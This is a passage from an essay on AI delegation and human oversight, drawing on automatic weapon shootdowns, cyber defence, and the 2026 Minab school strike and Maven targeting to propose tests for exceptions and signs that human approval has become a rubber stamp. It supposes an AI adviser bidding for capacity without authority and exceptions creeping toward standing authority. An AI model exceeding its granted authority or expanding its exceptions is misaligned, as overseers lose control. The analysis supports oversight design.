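Independent infrastructure matters when an organisation risks losing access and not just paying more. The organisation might keep a second supplier, its own data centre, or copies of its records that the adviser cannot alter. These are not independent in practice if the adviser manages both the main system and the backup, because one fault or hostile act can then disable both. A backup is also not much use if only the adviser knows how to run it. Switching to the backup for a day would show whether staff can still do the work.

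Legal power to reverse outcomes would make a fast win less final. Stock exchanges have some of this power. After American share prices briefly collapsed in May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from earlier ones. When Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, they cancelled trades in only six of about 150 affected shares, because prices in the others had not moved far enough to qualify. The rules were deliberately narrow so that traders could rely on most trades being final. A market for computing capacity could allow a similar review for a day after each sale, unless the buyer had already used the capacity to do something irreversible.

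Courts can also make a company pay for harm it has caused, but usually only much later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even when they comply with new safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough by itself. Liability works only while the winner is weak enough for a court to enforce a judgment against it.

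The comparison with submarines is weakest when the rival is growing. A few hundred warheads can destroy a country's cities whether the enemy has one thousand warheads or two thousand, so a submarine force keeps most of its value without growing, but a computing reserve loses value as the rival's capacity increases. If the rival doubles its capacity every year, a reserve that equals 10 per cent of that capacity today and stays the same size will equal 2.5 per cent in two years. The board would have to keep enlarging the reserve, and it might not be able to if missed windows were slowing its own growth.

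Survivors of a nuclear attack also know within hours that it was real and that the time for waiting is over. An organisation that loses customers, suppliers and researchers to a faster rival may never get such a clear signal, and each loss may look small enough to tolerate. It has to decide in advance how much it is willing to lose before changing strategy.

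## Setting exceptions and noticing when restraint has failed

Some attacks land within a minute or two, so a crew that waits for a considered decision takes the damage, and a reserve is no help if the crew doesn't survive to use it. Armed forces began authorizing machines to act alone against such attacks decades ago, and their experience is the best guide to where a policy of letting fast windows pass needs exceptions.

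### Why ships and air defences have automatic modes

A missile flying 5 metres above the sea stays below the horizon of a ship's radar mounted 20 metres up until it is about 28 kilometres away. It then reaches the ship in about 100 seconds at 280 metres a second, or 35 seconds at 800 metres a second. In that time the crew has to notice it, identify it and shoot it down, and several missiles may arrive together. Many warships therefore carry a weapon such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic.

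Leaving such a weapon off can be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, the crew fired nothing in defence, and 37 sailors died.

Human approval under the same pressure can also be deadly. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew took it for a fighter descending to attack, although the ship's computers were correctly recording that it was climbing. The captain had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire, which was too little time to find the mistake.

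### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

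The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars, so the crew believed that they were the target. The Tornado did not return the automatic radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had no good way to compare their screen with the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying missiles were too broad and that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

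A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery, but nobody was hurt. Batteries then kept their launchers on standby. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Operators saw a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once without an order to fire and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

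Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and the batteries shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. But Iraq fired only nine missiles that the batteries had to engage, so two of their eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. As with the adviser's false alarms, this share was high because real threats were rare.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, observed that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never made. The board called for more operator oversight and control, better identification equipment, and better links between batteries. The batteries appear to have stopped all nine missiles, and the board did not propose abolishing the automatic mode.

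### Cyberattacks and automatic defence

The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminal intruders take to move from the first computer they enter to another on the same network. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and mainly sees those on its own customers, so its average may not hold everywhere. Even so, a board that needs six hours to act would usually give an intruder more than five hours to spread.

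Security teams therefore let software act without asking. It blocks suspicious files, disconnects infected computers from the network and suspends accounts that an intruder seems to have taken over. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can do all three when it has strong evidence of an attack, and administrators can undo these actions afterwards.

Being able to undo an act makes false alarms much cheaper. Suppose that disconnecting a computer by mistake costs £200 in lost work, that an intrusion that spreads costs £200,000, and that disconnecting the computer prevents this half the time. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, the software should act when

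p × £100,000 > (1 − p) × £200,

which is true whenever p is above about 0.2 per cent. On these figures it is worth disconnecting the computer even if only one alarm in 500 is real. (Staff would hardly put up with 499 needless interruptions, and an attacker could set off alarms on purpose to paralyse the organisation, so a sensible threshold is higher.) The Patriot crews had no such margin, because a false alarm could cost lives.

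Defensive software can also do great harm by itself. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. An action that looks reversible may not be if it disables the systems needed to undo it.

### Five tests for an exception

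These cases suggest five conditions that an automatic response should meet:

1. It is defensive. The system protects something its owners already have, against an attack that has already begun. If expected attacks counted too, almost any seizure could pass as defence, as it did for the states that began preventive wars.
2. It is narrow. The owners can describe in advance what the system may act against and what it may do. The Tornado's crew died partly because the description of a hostile missile also fitted their aircraft.
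3. It is brief. The authority ends with the attack or after a fixed time, whichever comes first. A system left on for ten days meets ten times as many friendly aircraft as one left on for a day.
4. It is reversible. People can undo the act with means that the act itself cannot disable.
5. People review it afterwards, including the near misses. The F-16 incident gave nine days' warning of the F/A-18's loss.

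The second Patriot shootdown also shows that people have to know which mode the system is in, or the limits exist only on paper.

Shooting down a missile fails the fourth test. Armed forces accept this because they may otherwise lose a ship and its crew, and because very little else looks like a missile skimming the waves at great speed. The other limits should be stricter when nobody can undo the act. For instance, a ship's crew could limit automatic fire to objects too fast to be airliners and switch it on only when they expect an attack.

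The exceptions also do well on the break-even test. A gun or a program that follows a fixed rule has almost no chance of taking permanent control from its owners, so q is close to zero and the main risk is ordinary error.

The adviser's bid at 02:00 does not qualify for an exception. The block of capacity never belonged to the board, and the adviser could always claim it needed the block to keep the rival from becoming dangerous. A better exception would let the adviser freeze outgoing payments until 09:00 if somebody started draining the board's accounts. A false alarm would delay some payments, and the board could lift the freeze in the morning.

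### How restraint lapses without a vote

The board can find a written exception by reading its minutes, but it is much harder to notice that members still approve every act and no longer examine any.

Restraint can fail without anyone making a bad decision. In the first month, members question each recommendation, and the AI adviser usually turns out to be right. They start asking fewer questions, because checking a system that is right 99 times out of 100 feels like a waste of time. The staff who did the checking move to other work. A year later, the policy still requires a human to approve every recommendation, but the chair does so with little review.

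*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) lists what reviewers need to contest a machine's output: time, information, incentives and real mental engagement. The chair in the taxi lacks at least time and information. The list also explains why a second approver often adds little, since that person usually sees the same report and may assume the first has checked it.

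Automation bias is one reason engagement fades. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who imagined the automated blockade of Cuba, studied who is most prone to this bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, could then receive advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

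Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also relied more on the advice when the task was harder, and less when they were confident in their own ability. They were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the results cannot show how often an officer would approve a wrong target. They do suggest that a short introductory course could make a reviewer worse, by teaching just enough about AI to make them trust it too much.

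### The Minab school and the dispute over AI targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. According to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there. Their finding is not a court verdict. ProPublica reported that President Trump had blamed Iran in March without offering evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States had not formally accepted responsibility by late September.

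The underlying mistake is fairly well documented. The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, it gained a fence separating it from the base, three public entrances and a painted sports field between 2013 and 2016. American targeting records still listed it as part of the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that officials said the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry pointed to an American strike and an intelligence error.

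AI's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps officers plan strikes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose unnamed sources said Maven had included the school among its recommended targets and some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late October.

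Other unnamed sources blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base was probably on a list of targets that analysts had compiled over decades, and that they missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school that an internet search could have found. The accounts disagree more about blame than about events, since an analyst could have listed the site years ago, Maven could have recommended it from that list, and an officer could have approved the recommendation. Nobody in either account claims that software ordered the attack.

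Two legal blogs doubt that anyone can separate the causes so neatly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can make such failures worse by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Völkerrechtsblog makes a similar objection to an internal American report that is said to have called the strike a common human error. The objection is plausible, but until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, nobody outside it can tell how much difference Maven made in Minab.

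Whoever is right, the school had stood in the same place for years, so it was not a fast window. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The pressure came from the number of targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, about 340 a day or one every four minutes. Giving each target an hour of independent review would have taken about 43 people working eight hours a day. Large armed forces can spare that many people, so the pace of the war did not by itself rule out careful checking.

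Central Command has since made part of its review more automatic. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also summarising Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Some targeting experts had suggested a comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Flagging inconsistencies is a safer use of speed than recommending targets, because a mistaken flag delays a strike while a mistaken recommendation may cause one. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases. There is also little sign that AI targeting protects civilians by default. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

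Newswav reported that Admiral Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Witnesses told Congress in September that such approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The promise and the warning can both be accurate, so an organisation needs to measure what its approvals consist of.

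### Signs of hidden delegation

The simplest measurement compares approval time with reading time. If the adviser's reports are 1,500 words long, a member who reads 250 words a minute needs six minutes to read one, and longer to check it. If half of all approvals arrive within 40 seconds, most of those members are approving reports they have not read. The median is more useful to the board than the average, because a few long deliberations can raise the average and hide hundreds of instant approvals.

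A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, since a good adviser gives members little to refuse. The board can test whether members catch errors by having an auditor plant seriously flawed recommendations, with a safeguard that stops the adviser from carrying them out. If members approve all 20 planted errors, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they catch fewer than 14 per cent of such errors. Members who know about the tests may also read more carefully. Where people see almost none of the work, as with Anthropic's AI agents, even a healthy refusal rate would be weak evidence that they are catching errors.

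Exceptions that never expire are the easiest sign of failed restraint to count. Each exception should have an end date, and renewing it should require the same justification as granting it. If the board granted three exceptions in its first year, has eleven in its third and has never let one lapse, it has given the AI something close to standing authority without debating the change. The board should also watch for exceptions that grow in scope. Permission to freeze payments may become permission to move money to a safer account, and then to a more profitable one.

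### Signs that letting windows pass costs too much

The board could also persist with restraint long after it has stopped making sense. The clearest warning is a market share that falls every quarter for long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. If the share were equally likely to rise or fall each quarter, four straight falls would happen by chance one time in 16, and six one time in 64.

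Even a real decline may have other causes. Suppose the share drops from 40 to 34 per cent in six quarters, and the recorded missed windows account for only one of those six points. Delegating would then do little about the other five. The board should ask someone other than the adviser to estimate how much of the decline came from missed windows, including the effect of what rivals did with the prizes.

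An irreversible loss should prompt a review, even if it is the only one. If a rival uses a twenty-minute opening to sign the only available supplier to an exclusive ten-year contract, the board has learned that at least some of its windows are decisive.

Rivals who delegate without mishap are also evidence against restraint, but weak evidence at first. Suppose five rivals have each given their systems standing authority for two years and none has suffered a disaster. Those ten combined years are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of up to 26 per cent a year for each rival. If fifty rivals had the same record, the limit would fall to about 3 per cent. The calculation assumes that the board would hear of a disaster, but companies seldom advertise their failures, and a rival that is slowly losing control of its system may look very successful in the meantime.

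A shared record of accidents would make this evidence more useful. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association) describes a proposal for a military repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Mackiewicz (2026) goes further in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calling for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Near misses matter most in such a record because they are much more common than disasters and so reveal risks sooner.

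If the signs show that restraint is doing too much harm, the board can try smaller changes before it considers granting general authority. It can enlarge its reserve, decide faster, or add an exception for the one kind of window where missing it does the damage.

### Who may change the policy

The people who can loosen the policy should not be the ones who gain most from speed. That excludes the adviser, the manager whose bonus depends on winning capacity, and the chair acting alone at 02:04. Loosening the policy could reasonably require a vote of the full board and the consent of an auditor who has seen the results of the planted errors. The board also has to examine the evidence properly before it votes, or the adviser would control the policy in practice despite the board's formal authority.

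Restrictions should be much easier to tighten than to loosen. Any member should be able to suspend an exception immediately, since doing so by mistake usually means missing a few windows, while granting one by mistake may result in a loss of control.

Any loosening of the policy should take effect only after a delay, say 30 days, so that the board cannot loosen it to seize a window that is already open. During a window, the board would have little to rely on except the adviser's account. A rival that knew the board could waive the policy under pressure would also have a reason to stage an emergency. And if the board could waive the policy whenever the prize looked large enough, the policy would not restrain anyone in the cases that matter most.

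Because of the delay, the board will miss a real and decisive window if one opens the day after it recognises that its policy is wrong. Regular reviews, perhaps every quarter, make this less likely by helping the board recognise the error sooner, but they cannot rule it out.

Governments face the same question under more pressure. President Trump has ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, while US forces press ahead with AI in large operations. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken human control. *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* describes a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would require senior defence officials to approve "high-consequence" uses, such as lethal targeting, and to notify Congress. This would involve people who are not running the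 operation in the decision, although notification would not give Congress a veto.

Suppliers are poorly placed to enforce limits on their customers. In February the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic had proposed for its contract, and Anthropic objected. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. A limit that depends on one supplier lasts only until the customer finds another, so it has to be written into the customer's own rules or the law.
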